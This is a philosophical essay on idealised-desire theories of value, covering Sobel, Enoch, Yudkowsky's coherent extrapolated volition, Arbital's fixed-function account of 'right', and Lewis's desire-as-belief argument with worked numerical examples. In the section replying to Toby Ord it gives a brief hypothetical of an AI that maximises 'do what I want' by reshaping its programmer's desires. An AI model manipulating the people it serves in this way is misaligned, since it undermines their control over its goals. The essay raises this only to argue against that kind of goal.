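Reitsma's account also fits the case of Fred, who wants the diamond and asks for the wrong box. It even allows for some mistakes about ends, since people can misunderstand what they most deeply desire, as many discover in a midlife crisis. In all these cases the person has an actual desire but has misunderstood it or failed to serve it. The account is less useful when the person has no such desire yet and would acquire one only by learning more.

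### Sobel: wanting the thing as it is

Sobel accepts Enoch's challenge to find a new reason for idealising. He agrees that idealisation is meant to get some independent fact right, but denies that the fact has to be about value.

His model is the ice-cream test. A careful tester cleanses people's palates, varies the order of the flavours, and makes sure that people are about equally hungry for each one and that no trace of toothpaste spoils the first. The tester can do all this double-blind, without any view about which flavour should win. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of what each flavour is like to eat, but they don't detect a real favourite that exists independently of her liking it.

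An agent forms a picture of an option, and then she wants the option or doesn't. The watch example does not separate these two steps. The picture can be accurate or inaccurate, because what the option would be like does not depend on what she wants. But once the picture is accurate, nothing further has to be true for her want to be the right one. Information therefore improves the picture, and her wanting the option can still be what makes it valuable for her. Enoch's argument works against idealisations meant to improve the wanting itself, but Sobel's idealisation is meant to improve only the picture.

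Sobel argues that a want based on an accurate picture should have more authority because a want based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the option at all. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would get. Afterwards she might well say she never really wanted *that*. Sobel therefore thinks informed wants form a natural group, which we can pick out without checking whether they lead to the verdicts we like.

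The qualification "in a sense" matters because Sobel admits that it is still sensible to say that the woman wants to marry this man. Her desire is about him even though she is wrong about what life with him would be like, just as a false belief about Paris is still about Paris. One could ask why a desire should be any better for responding to the real nature of its object, since desires, unlike beliefs, don't aim at truth. The best answer is probably that she can only get the real option. If wanting something is what makes getting it good for her, it matters whether she wants what she would actually get.

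Another possible justification is that information makes people more rational, and deferring to more rational wants isn't arbitrary. Sobel mentions this but sets it aside because it doesn't fit what idealisers have asked for. Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only accurate imagination. Presumably they thought that many truths, such as the exact number of molecules in a scoop of ice cream, would add nothing to the agent's sense of what an option is like.

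Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't provide an accurate forecast. He had argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately forecast all their possible first kisses, because after several of them a kiss is no longer like a first one. The difficulties about comparing whole lives therefore count against the reason for idealising as well as against the adviser.

### Do actual wants have a head start?

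Sobel also denies that subjectivists should begin with actual wants and depart from them only for a special reason. Enoch defended this starting point by arguing that a person's good must not be alien to her. But people rarely feel alienated from something just because they didn't know they would like it. If someone would enjoy butter pecan ice cream, it suits her even if she has never thought of trying it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd not to ask for fear that the answer might give them an alien desire.

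Some actual desires, however, are alien to the people who have them. An addict may wish he had no craving. A theory could exclude such desires without appealing to an ideal self. Donald Hubin counts only what people want for its own sake, together with the facts about how to get it, and Robert Noggle gives priority to desires with which a person identifies. Enoch replied that these restrictions face a challenge "exactly analogous" to the one about idealising. As Sobel observes, this leaves Enoch's default theory counting every actual desire, including the addict's craving, which makes it a poor way to keep a person's good from being alien to her.

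Sobel seems to be right about this when it comes to a person's good. But a theory of what someone values *now* has more reason to begin with her actual attitudes, because it is about her as she is. Butter pecan can suit a person who has no attitude to it, but that doesn't mean she already values it.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied to Sobel that the problem remains. He again describes theorists who want our responses to constitute normative facts but rarely allow all of our actual responses to do so. This version of the challenge applies to any selection among responses. Sobel can show that informed wants have something in common besides giving the right verdicts, but this doesn't establish that only informed wants can make things valuable, since a misinformed want is also a response and may be the person's strongest.

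A theory that selects among wants can still be subjective by the test that Wall and Sobel discuss in their 2025 paper, which is whether attitudes that need no warrant help to ground well-being. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla after tasting both carefully needs no warrant for her preference, even if the theory requires her picture of the flavours to be accurate. A theory that relies on her informed preference can therefore be subjective. If she had to prefer whichever flavour *deserved* it, her preference would need a warrant. But the test doesn't determine which warrantless attitudes to count, since a theory that counted only the wants people have on Tuesdays would apparently pass it too.

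### Beyond ice cream

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, considers the Tuesday theory, along with versions that count only the wants people have while wearing a hat or on heroin. He requires idealisation to be *procedural*, meaning it must not settle in advance which things are worth wanting. The Tuesday theory meets this requirement but is obviously arbitrary, so Sobel adds that the procedure should reveal what the agent genuinely cares about. His examples of procedural requirements are that her preferences rest on accurate forecasts and that they fit together.

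The ice-cream argument does not obviously support the second. Smith's example was a man who wants to help people made homeless by flood, fire or earthquake but not by drought. He may already picture droughts accurately, in which case correcting false pictures gives him no reason to acquire a new desire. Coherence alone can't settle whether his three desires reveal a general concern for disaster victims, which already extends to drought, or a concern about sudden loss, which doesn't because droughts are slow.

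Requiring the agent to be calm raises a similar difficulty. A man who is furious with his brother may want never to speak to him again. Anger often distorts how people see their options, so he may expect relief when he would in fact be lonely. In that case, accuracy is a good reason to let him cool down before we consult his wants. But he might foresee the loneliness clearly and want the break anyway. If cooling down removed this want, it would do so without correcting anything he believed or imagined.

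Even the ice-cream test depends on both the taster's condition and her information. Keeping her equally hungry for every flavour makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't determine how hungry she should be. She might prefer chocolate before dinner and lemon sorbet after it, and both preferences could rest on accurate impressions. We can choose between them by asking when she is going to eat the ice cream. That question doesn't help the man, because he would have to live with the break both when he is angry and when he is calm.

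Some biases are mistakes about facts. An employer who thinks that people with foreign accents work less hard is wrong about the applicants, and information could correct the mistake. But a mother who cares more about her own child than about a stranger's need not be wrong about either child. An idealisation that made her impartial would do more than correct her factual beliefs. It would also be a bad guide to what she values now, since her special concern for her child is one of the clearest examples of her present values.

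The person who cares less about pain the further off it is falls between these. Sobel discusses an extreme example from Derek Parfit, in which someone has no motivation to avoid future agony even after the best possible deliberation. He lists it with John Rawls's man who wants to spend his time counting blades of grass, and Allan Gibbard's coherent anorexic, who can't stand being plump enough to stay alive. These cases are hard for subjectivists about a person's good, who must either avoid the unattractive verdicts or explain why our intuitions count for less than they seem to. At least one of the cases is easier for a theory of present values, because if Rawls's man knows exactly what he is doing and still wants to count grass, it is quite natural to say that he values it.

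Sobel thinks subjectivism is most at home in matters of taste and expects to have to argue for extending it further. Kauppinen thinks the 2009 reply justifies at most one aspect of an idealising theory of a person's good, and that it can't extend to morality or art. He proposes a broader reason to idealise. Acting on uncorrected responses gets us into trouble by our own standards, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, so we learn to rely on responses that avoid it. To live together, we consult the standpoint of an informed, sympathetic and impartial spectator. To look after our long-term interests, we gather information, consider how our choices will affect the satisfaction of our later desires, and try to make our desires cohere.

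This gives the furious brother a reason to calm down, since he may regret what he does in anger, and it assumes no value independent of what people want. But the trouble counts as trouble only because it involves things people already want to avoid, so the correction gets its authority from actual wants. Kauppinen is also explaining which attitudes are fitting, not what someone values now. A change in attitude can prevent trouble by removing something the person values. Caring less about singing might spare a woman years of disappointment if she longs to be a professional singer but lacks the talent. That could be a reason for her to care less, but it hardly shows that singing matters little to her today.

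### Which changes reveal a present value

Dorsey argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise attitudes, though in a different way than most subjectivists think. Kelley reports that Dorsey idealises only valuing, so what a person actually values already depends on what she would think under better conditions. This changes the force of the watch objection, because we are no longer preferring an improved attitude to an actual one.

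A glass is fragile now because of what would happen if someone dropped it, even though the dropped glass would not be an improved version of the one on the shelf. Similarly, if what someone would ideally want can show what she values now, her present values can depend on it without any appeal to independent value. But if we softened the glass in a furnace before dropping it, we would learn little about how fragile it was on the shelf. Likewise, an idealisation that changes what a person cares about may show only what the changed person values.

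Sobel's argument sets a similar limit, since it supports removing wants better than it supports adding them. When the woman learns what marriage to her sweetheart would be like and stops wanting it, we can plausibly say that she never valued *that* marriage. But the person who has never tasted pineapple has no want based on a false picture that accurate information could correct.

Reflection, as people usually understand it, includes much more than correcting one's picture of the facts. Suppose a student knows in detail how farmers keep chickens and doesn't care. She then reads a philosophical argument about animal suffering and starts to care a great deal. The argument may have made her notice that a hen's fear is much like her dog's, which has always mattered to her. In that case it improved her picture of the hens, and we could say that their fear mattered to her, in a way, all along.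 But if she had noticed the similarity years ago and the argument changed what she cares about, the ice-cream test gives us no reason to think she already had her new concern.

The student's own standards for changing her mind might give us a reason to count her ideal wants for more. Sobel mentions a similar proposal by Rosati, on which the ideal conditions that count are those a person accepts as authoritative when sober and aware. If the student already thought that she should follow good arguments even when they disturb her habits, her new concern has some connection with her earlier outlook. If she had no such standard, it is hard to see why her caring about hens now would show that she valued their welfare last year.

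## Extrapolated volition: value as the output of a fixed function

The student who already thought she should follow good arguments had her own standard for changing her mind. Standards like hers are central to extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what a person would want if they extended their present way of deciding with more knowledge, thought and self-understanding. He introduced the idea in 2004 as a goal for a very capable AI and later made it part of a theory of what "right" means, though the goal could be sensible even if the theory is false.

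### The 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky worried that anyone who wrote a list of moral principles into a powerful AI would get some of them wrong and might never be able to correct them. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell such a machine to promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead study people's minds and work out what they would want if they were better placed to judge. He called this procedure a *dynamic* and warned that calling its output a person's volition does not make it so. For example, a program could imagine a potted plant in Fred's place, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition.

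The proposal depends on which changes the AI imagines in people. First, they would know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. Second, they would think faster or better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate set of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show them how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Third, they would be more like the people they wish they were, so the AI would leave out Fred's hatred of Steve. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell, partly because real people influence each other and partly because company can make them kinder.

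Sobel's argument about accurate pictures supports the change in knowledge and perhaps some of the extra thinking. It gives little support to the other changes, which can alter what a person cares about. Yudkowsky justifies those by saying that people want them, and he builds this into the proposal with the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". A person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits she would want it to. Suppose Fred envies his neighbour and would rather his envy did not influence anything important. The AI first determines whether Fred wants the envy included, and only then determines what his volition favours.

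In the formula *V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*)), a theorist could choose one idealisation *I* for everybody. The clause makes the idealisation depend on the agent's meta-values, so that

*V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*ₐ(*a*)).

This looks circular, because it isn't clear which Fred decides what to include. Today's Fred may let ignorance distort the choice, but we can't consult the idealised Fred until we have the idealisation. Yudkowsky agrees that we can't ask what definition of wisdom someone would choose if they were wiser, since the question uses the word it is meant to define. But we can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting person for a better definition, and repeat. In symbols, the programmers supply a first idealisation *I*₀, the agent *I*₀(*a*) chooses *I*₁, the agent *I*₁(*a*) chooses *I*₂, and so on, perhaps until the choice stops changing.

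This removes the circularity, but Fred has no say over *I*₀. Most people would probably accept more knowledge and faster thought as a starting point, though the Muggletonians would have refused because they expected Reason to turn them into Satan.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need a lot of education and argument before one at a medium distance seemed obvious, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

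Yudkowsky thinks people who are helping a friend should extrapolate that friend's wishes only a short distance. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because humans extrapolate badly and are too keen to run other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, but it should be more cautious about acting than about holding back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way.

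The 2004 proposal is about humanity as a whole, so it must also handle conflicts between people's volitions. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where many extrapolated volitions agree strongly and clearly, which he calls *coherence*. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He expects extrapolation to remove some disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or on impulses people would disown. He also expects goodwill to add up in a way that hatred does not, because two hostile groups want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well, as Gandhi did, want much the same thing.

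None of this guarantees agreement, and Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense. He would let the programmers try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but not force an answer from volitions that don't share one. By the end of the essay he had changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement. He came to see them mainly as suggestions for a society people might later choose, because an AI that had to compromise on everything could never get rid of a bad rule about compromise.

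Arbital's simple answer to partial disagreement is that if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. One person's preferences can also be incoherent. She might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could still help her by offering all three at once, or by working out what she would ask for if she knew her preferences were circular. It could also let her choose the toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

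It is harder to find a fair rule for bargaining between people. Nick Bostrom's parliament lets a minority spend most of its influence on the one issue it cares about, which might allow a small number of animal-rights activists to protect animals. But the bargaining has to start from some view of what happens if it fails. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to the version in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, then failure is worth

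0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99%, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over all the resources in exchange for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this starting point. The example shows that even perfect knowledge of what each person ideally wants would not tell us how to combine those wants, and a parliament of one person's possible selves would need a starting point too.

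### Counting apples

In 2004 Yudkowsky denied that the AI's output would have any moral authority. If it disagreed with him, he would not be obliged to change his mind, since the extrapolation might have gone wrong. But he also wrote that the best he could do was to take the reply he would give after such an extrapolation and "call it the right answer".

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* develops that remark into a theory. It starts from what most people believe about right and wrong, which is that we can be mistaken about what is right, that we can learn more and improve our views, and that an uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody notices. The article rejects one explanation of these beliefs, that right acts have an extra property, like an invisible label, which people detect imperfectly. Its reasons are that there are no such labels, that our brains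 could not detect them if there were, and that it is not obvious why we should care about them.

Suppose there are six apples on a table. Six is the output of a function that takes a description of the table and counts the apples, though the number isn't written on any of them. People can miscount, notice the mistake and count again. There are six apples even when nobody is looking, and a pill that made everyone see seven would not add one. If human history had gone differently, our brains might have computed something other than a count, but there would still have been six apples. Someone who is completely confused about what numbers are can still be sure that the number of apples is not a paperclip.

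On this theory, "right" refers to the output of a similar but far larger function. It takes possible acts and states of the world as inputs, and starts from everything the person now values, which for most people includes life, health, happiness and many other things. It also includes the arguments that might change those values, and the person's standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes her mind. Arbital's example of the latter is a rotating spiral on a screen that hacks the viewer's brain. The spiral might change her values without giving her a reason that meets her own standards.

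Nobody can write this function down or compute all of it, so people guess at its output, as they might guess how many grains of sand are on a beach. If a trustworthy AI worked out that, after enough thought, a woman would not want to eat cows, she would learn something from that result about whether eating cows is right.

The theory suggests a reply to Enoch's argument about the watch: the right answer doesn't depend on what the woman currently thinks, so more information and thought can bring her closer to it. But this reply mostly shifts the problem to how the rightness function is defined. We can define counting without mentioning anyone's brain, which is how we know that someone who sees seven apples has miscounted. Nobody can define the rightness function except as the function a particular mind is trying to compute. Enoch could therefore ask why the improved mind counts as computing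 the same function more accurately rather than a different one.

### The pill

Suppose someone offers a woman a pill that would make her think it right to murder twelve-year-olds. It would be absurd for her to conclude that the pill is good because the murders will be right once she has taken it. But her reasoning would hold under a careless version of the theory, in which "right" means whatever an agent would want after reflection. If the pill changed her deeply enough, taking it would make the murders right.

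Arbital avoids this by using her present mind to fix the function. Let *R*ₐ be the function her mind picks out before she takes the pill, *R*ₚ the function it would pick out afterwards, and *s* the situation in which she takes the pill and kills a child. When she asks today whether the killing would be right, she is asking for *R*ₐ(*s*), whereas *R*ₚ(*s*) would show only whether her altered self would approve. Because *R*ₐ stays fixed, the pill changes what she wants but not what is right.

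Philosophers call a word that works this way a *rigid designator*. If people had also used "leg" for tails, dogs would still have had four legs, because we describe those dogs in the language we actually speak.

Her altered desires still matter as facts about the situation. A pill that made her love olives might well make it a good idea to serve her olives, because *R*ₐ presumably gives weight to people's enjoyment. *R*ₐ gives no comparable weight to a desire to murder.

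Yudkowsky explains why the function has to be fixed in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord had summarised the view as saying that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejects this summary and describes an AI with the goal "Do what I want". If its programmer weakly wants X, the AI scores 20 for producing twenty units of X. If the programmer strongly wants Y, it scores 60 for producing thirty units of Y. If X is hard to get and Y is as plentiful as iron atoms, the AI does best by making the programmer strongly want Y. We can't prevent this by forbidding the AI to change the programmer, since even a conversation changes people a little.

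Yudkowsky compares two calculators. One works out what 2 + 3 is, and the other works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. The second would be correct whatever it displayed. Yudkowsky thinks people who ask what is right are like the first calculator. They are asking what will keep their friends safe, how everyone can have more fun, and a great many other things, rather than what they will end up deciding. Moral arguments can change their answers and even what they count as an argument, but all these changes come from one starting point.

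This is an advantage over a simple constitutive theory. Murdering a child is wrong because of what it does to the child, and the woman's psychology explains only why her word "wrong" refers to that sort of thing. The theory also bears on Lewis's worry that different dispositions would have made for different values. On Arbital's theory, people with those dispositions would have meant something different by "value". That is less alarming, but it may seem little better to someone who wanted to show that those people were *mistaken*.

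### What the fixing costs

Arbital explicitly gives up the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. It calls this idea moral internalism, though philosophers more often use that name for the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. An AI that wants only paperclips could fully understand that killing everyone is unjust and still do it, because it isn't trying to do what is right.

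That seems acceptable for a paperclip machine, but harder to accept for people. Two sisters might disagree about whether to tell their dying father the truth. If their functions give different outputs even after they have heard every argument, then each sister says something true when she calls her own choice right, and they do not contradict each other, which would surely surprise them. A defender can reply that nobody knows their own function, and that people have enough in common for most moral arguments to be worth having. This explains why the sisters should keep talking, but not what they would still disagree about if they knew everything. Arbital itself describes it as unlikely that every human embodies the same moral questions.

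Another problem is that the theory fixes the function separately for each person at each moment. Suppose the woman took the pill yesterday and has forgotten about it, so her present mind is the altered one. If someone offers her an antidote, she can reason as she did about the pill, that it would make her want to spare children but wouldn't make it right to spare them. The theory therefore gives her a reason to refuse the pill beforehand but no reason to reverse its effects afterwards.

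How serious this is depends on how much the pill changed. If it only added a desire, she may still believe that drugs shouldn't settle moral questions. She would then reject the desire when she learned where it came from, so her extrapolated volition would probably still oppose the murders. But if the pill also rewrote her standards for a good argument, she has nothing left with which to correct the change.

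A defender could say that the theory doesn't privilege the present any more than the word "here" privileges the speaker's location. Someone who asks what is right has to ask it at some time, with the standards she has at that time. This seems correct as a description of deliberation, but it doesn't explain why standards that came from her upbringing deserve more authority than ones that came from a pill. The two may feel the same to her.

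The problem is much smaller for a theory of what someone values now, because such a theory has to start from the person's present mind. If the pill really has changed everything about the woman, it is horrible but plausible that she now values murder. It is much less plausible that murder is now right, even in her own sense of "right". So the approach seems to work better as an account of present values than as an account of morality, which it was originally meant to be.

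### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no definition of "good" in other terms can be correct. Applied to this theory, his argument is that if "good" meant "what extrapolated volition favours", asking whether what extrapolated volition favours is good would be as trivial as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. The question is not trivial, so the two expressions can't mean the same thing.

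Arbital replies that the identity was never supposed to be obvious. People start with feelings that some acts are right but no theory of what those feelings are about. They might conclude only after a lot of argument that extrapolated volition makes the best sense of what they were doing all along. Similarly, the number of primes below 100 is necessarily 25, but someone can understand the question and still have to work out the answer.

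This is a good reply to Moore's argument as it stands. However, a person could follow every step of the case for extrapolated volition and still wonder whether her fully reflective self would be good, whereas it makes no sense to keep wondering whether there are 25 primes below 100 once we have counted them.

A defender can ask her what she is afraid of. If she fears that her reflective self would be cruel, then her dislike of cruelty is one of her present values and already part of the function, as are her standards for which changes to accept. An extrapolation that ignored them would not be her extrapolated volition. If her doubt appeals to no standard that she holds or could come to hold, it is hard to say what she is worried about. Someone who believes in values independent of all of us will answer that she is worried that everyone's standards might be wrong together. The theory rules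 out that possibility, so whether Moore's question stays open depends largely on whether the possibility makes sense.

### What can an extrapolation start from?

In 2022 Alex Flint proposed several thought experiments about whether we know enough to extrapolate anyone. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner maps a house, locates itself on the map and plans how to clean the floor. We know exactly what its goal is, how it plans and how it updates its map, so it should be the easiest possible case. Suppose we extrapolate it by giving it a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planning algorithm. It would now clean the whole Earth, but it would never question whether clean floors matter, however long it spent cleaning. We could have read its goal from its code without extrapolating anything.

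Flint contrasts this with a person who has spent their life conforming to local conventions. We would hope that reflection gave this person a broader view and perhaps some courage. It would be disappointing if it only taught them to conform more efficiently. Flint asks what it is about people that lets them grow in this way, and thinks that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't tell us. (Flint also asks why an AI should act on what an extrapolated person wants and not on what they dream.)

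One reply is that the theory gives the correct result for the vacuum. The vacuum's function contains a goal but no arguments that could change that goal and no standards for judging such arguments, so its ideal wants are the same as its actual ones, if it has wants at all. The conformist, by contrast, almost certainly cares about other things, such as honesty or their children, that sometimes conflict with convention, and reflection can start from those conflicts. If someone cared only about convention and had no standard by which to question it, the theory would imply that they value only conformity, which may be true of them.

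Babies are a harder case for this reply. Nearly all of them grow wiser, but Yudkowsky points out that the plan of becoming an adult human is in the baby's genes and its parents' heads, not in its psychology at six months. If we extrapolated only the baby's own mind, he suspects we might get a sort of super-infant with no interest in growing up. This was one reason he preferred to start from humanity's volitions together, so that other people's wishes could count in deciding how babies develop. An account of what one individual values can't use other people's wishes this way. We may then have to accept that a baby has few present values for ideal wants to define, and that a good upbringing creates values more than it reveals them.

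Flint's other example is a model of a person built from their tweets, a table of how likely each word is to follow each other word. Nobody would expect to get wisdom by extrapolating this model, because it contains almost nothing of the person. A large language model trained on the tweets of someone who writes constantly would contain more, but Flint sees no way to tell whether it would contain enough. A model clearly has to contain some minimum of information about the person, since otherwise a technique could extract wisdom from a one-pixel photograph of their face.

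The natural reply is that the person determines the function and the model is only evidence about it. There is a definite number of apples on the table even if a photograph of them is blurred. Yudkowsky envisioned a model of each mind as detailed as the task requires, though he thought even a crude one might predict some of what people would agree on.

Flint's worry remains a practical problem. We expect our wiser selves to surprise us, so we might not be able to tell a surprising truth from the nonsense that a poor model produces. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the outcome and either approve or stop it. That might catch a disaster, but a judge with today's values could also reject an outcome that those values would have led to after more thought.

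The reply also assumes that the person is a definite starting point. We could extrapolate from her beliefs and desires alone, from these together with her habits and moods, or from the state of every neuron. A description of her beliefs and desires leaves out that she is easily swayed when tired. If we describe every neuron, we include this, but we then have to decide whether her tiredness is part of how she judges or interferes with her judgement. More detail about her brain won't settle that, because the question is which function her brain is supposed to compute.

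## How a present value can approximate an ideal want

Even if we knew which function a person's brain is supposed to compute, her present values could approximate its output in two ways. They could be an estimate of ideal wants that are already fixed, as a climber might guess a mountain's height without affecting it. Or they could be an early stage of a process that has not settled, as a first draft is an early stage of a novel. In that case her ideal wants don't exist yet, and her present values partly determine what they will be.

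An estimate of a mountain's height is wrong if it differs from the actual height, but a draft can differ from the finished novel without containing a mistake. Suppose a woman thinks at thirty that she values living alone and at forty that she doesn't. If her values are drafts of her ideal wants, she may have been right both times. If they are estimates, she was wrong at least once, unless her ideal wants changed in between.

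### Estimates of a fixed target

Let *x* be an option, such as living alone, and let *U\**(*x*) be how strongly the woman's ideal self would want it for her. She doesn't know *U\**, but she can have degrees of belief about it, which philosophers call *credences*. If her present value for *x* is an estimate, it should be the average of the values that *U\**(*x*) might have, weighted by her credence in each:

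*V*(*x*) = E[*U\**(*x*)].

E stands for "expectation", the usual name for such an average. *V*(*x*) is the value an agent gives to a single option, whereas *V*(*a*) earlier stood for all her present values together. The new formula also replaces the vague "≈" with a definite relation.

Nora is deciding whether to live alone or with other people, and she has two hypotheses about her ideal wants. On hypothesis 1, her ideal self would give solitude 10 and company 4. On hypothesis 2, it would give solitude 2 and company 8. Her credence in hypothesis 1 is 0.25, so

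*V*(solitude) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4

*V*(company) = 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.

So at present Nora values company more. Both her estimates are fairly accurate if hypothesis 2 is true, but if hypothesis 1 is true, her estimate for solitude is far too low and she has ranked the options in the wrong order. An expected value is the best estimate she can make from what she knows, but it may not be close to the truth.

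Nora could spend a month alone before she decides. She thinks she would enjoy it with probability 0.9 if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.3 if hypothesis 2 is true. Her overall probability of enjoying it is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. By Bayes' rule, enjoying the month would raise her credence in hypothesis 1 to 0.225 / 0.45 = 0.5, and not enjoying it would lower her credence to 0.025 / 0.55, or about 0.05.

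| | Credence in hypothesis 1 | Value of solitude | Value of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the month | 0.25 | 4 | 7 |
| If she enjoys it | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| If she doesn't | about 0.05 | about 2.36 | about 7.82 |

Nora would learn something about her values from the month, but it wouldn't help her decide, because even enjoying it would only make her indifferent. With a sharper test, in which her chance of enjoying the month under hypothesis 2 was only 0.1, enjoying it would raise solitude to 8 and lower company to 5, so she would change her mind.

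Before the month begins, Nora's expected later value for solitude is 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 2.36, which is 4, the same as its value now. This always holds for an estimate, because if Nora expected the evidence to raise it on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. A change she can foresee on average is therefore not this kind of learning. For example, she might know that everyone gets used to living alone after a few weeks, and so expect to rate solitude at 6 however the month goes. That rise would come from habit and would not be evidence about her ideal wants.

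But the average can also stay the same when she learns nothing. Suppose a drug would raise or lower her rating of solitude by 2, depending on a coin toss. Her expected later rating would still be 4, but neither change would be evidence about what she ideally wants.

Nora's calculation also assumes that the numbers in the two hypotheses are on a common scale. If we multiply both numbers in hypothesis 1 by four, to get 40 and 16, the ideal self it describes would still make the same choices, even between gambles. But solitude would be worth 11.5 to Nora and company 10, so her ranking would reverse. Voorhoeve's case of the artist and the banker raised the same difficulty, because each man's preferences were measured on a scale with its own 0 and 1.

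We might measure each possible ideal self's wants against something both would want equally, such as relief from toothache, but we can't tell from their choices alone that they want it equally. The comparison is easier on the tracking reading, because both hypotheses are then about one quantity, how good solitude would be for Nora. On the constitutive reading, we have to explain what makes a want in one possible ideal self as strong as a want in another.

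### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The expectation formula makes Nora's present values depend entirely on her beliefs about her ideal wants. In 1988 Lewis argued that a simple version of this idea, on which a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good, conflicts with standard decision theory. He was defending the view, which he took from David Hume, that beliefs and desires are separate states and no belief rationally requires a desire.

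Let *A* be the proposition that Nora lives alone next year, and *A*° the proposition that it would be good if she did. Let *P* stand for her credences, and measure desire from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is then

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°).

The expectation formula reduces to this if ideal wants have only two strengths, 1 for what is good and 0 for everything else.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a short version of Lewis's argument. Besides the thesis, it needs an assumption they call *invariance*, which is that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much a person desires *A*. If Nora learns *A*, her credence in *A*° becomes *P*(*A*°|*A*), her earlier credence in *A*° given *A*. By the thesis, this is also how much she now desires *A*. By invariance, she desires *A* as much as she did before, which was *P*(*A*°). So

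*P*(*A*°|*A*) = *P*(*A*°).

Nora must therefore regard whether she will live alone as independent of whether it would be good. Her credences might meet this condition today but stop meeting it when she learns something else. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.25 to each of four possibilities: she lives alone and it would be good, she lives alone and it wouldn't be, she doesn't but it would be good, and she doesn't and it wouldn't be. Then *P*(*A*°) and *P*(*A*°|*A*) are both 0.5. A friend who knows the truth now tells her only that she will live alone, or it would be good if she did, or both. This rules out the last possibility and leaves a credence of one third in each of the others. *P*(*A*°) rises to two thirds, but *P*(*A*°|*A*) stays at 0.5.

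So if Nora updates her credences in the normal way when she hears her friend, she can't satisfy the thesis and invariance both before and after. Lewis therefore rejected the thesis.

His original proof was more complicated. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that it concerned evidence that makes someone more confident of a proposition without making them certain. As Nora's credence in the proposition rises, her credence in *A*° changes linearly. The desirability of *A* is an average over the ways *A* could come true, weighted by her credence in each given *A*, so it changes as one linear function divided by another. Except in trivial cases, her credence in *A*° and the desirability of *A* can't stay equal through every change.

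Hájek and Pettit accept the result but find a gap in it. The proofs assume that *A*° is the same proposition before and after Nora changes her mind. This would be false if "good" were indexical, like "here", so that what it picks out depended on the speaker's state of mind. On a view they take from G. E. Moore, for example, someone who says a thing is good means that they approve of it. If Nora's attitudes change, the proposition her desire has to match then changes too, and the proofs no longer apply.

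As with the two sisters, people who disagree about what is good could then both be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong. That may be enough for arguments between people, but it fits less well with the idea that values are estimates, because Nora can correct an earlier estimate only if both estimates were of the same thing. Extrapolated volition fixes its function for a similar reason.

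Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and describe each possible world as a pair of states. The non-evaluative state covers facts such as who lives where, and the evaluative state settles what is good. If Nora's credence in each pair is the product of her credences in its two parts, *A* and *A*° are independent, and they stay independent as long as she learns only non-evaluative facts. Her friend's remark combined evaluative and non-evaluative facts, so it isn't surprising that it linked *A* and *A*°.

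Nora's month alone doesn't fit this construction. Whether she enjoys it is a non-evaluative fact, and she hoped to learn about her ideal wants from it. If her credences had the product form, she could learn nothing about value from such a fact. Bradley and List also mention the option of allowing the link between non-evaluative facts and value, and giving up invariance. If Nora thinks that living alone would be a sign that it is good for her, then learning that she will live alone should change how good she thinks it is. This option fits much better with the view that values are estimates.

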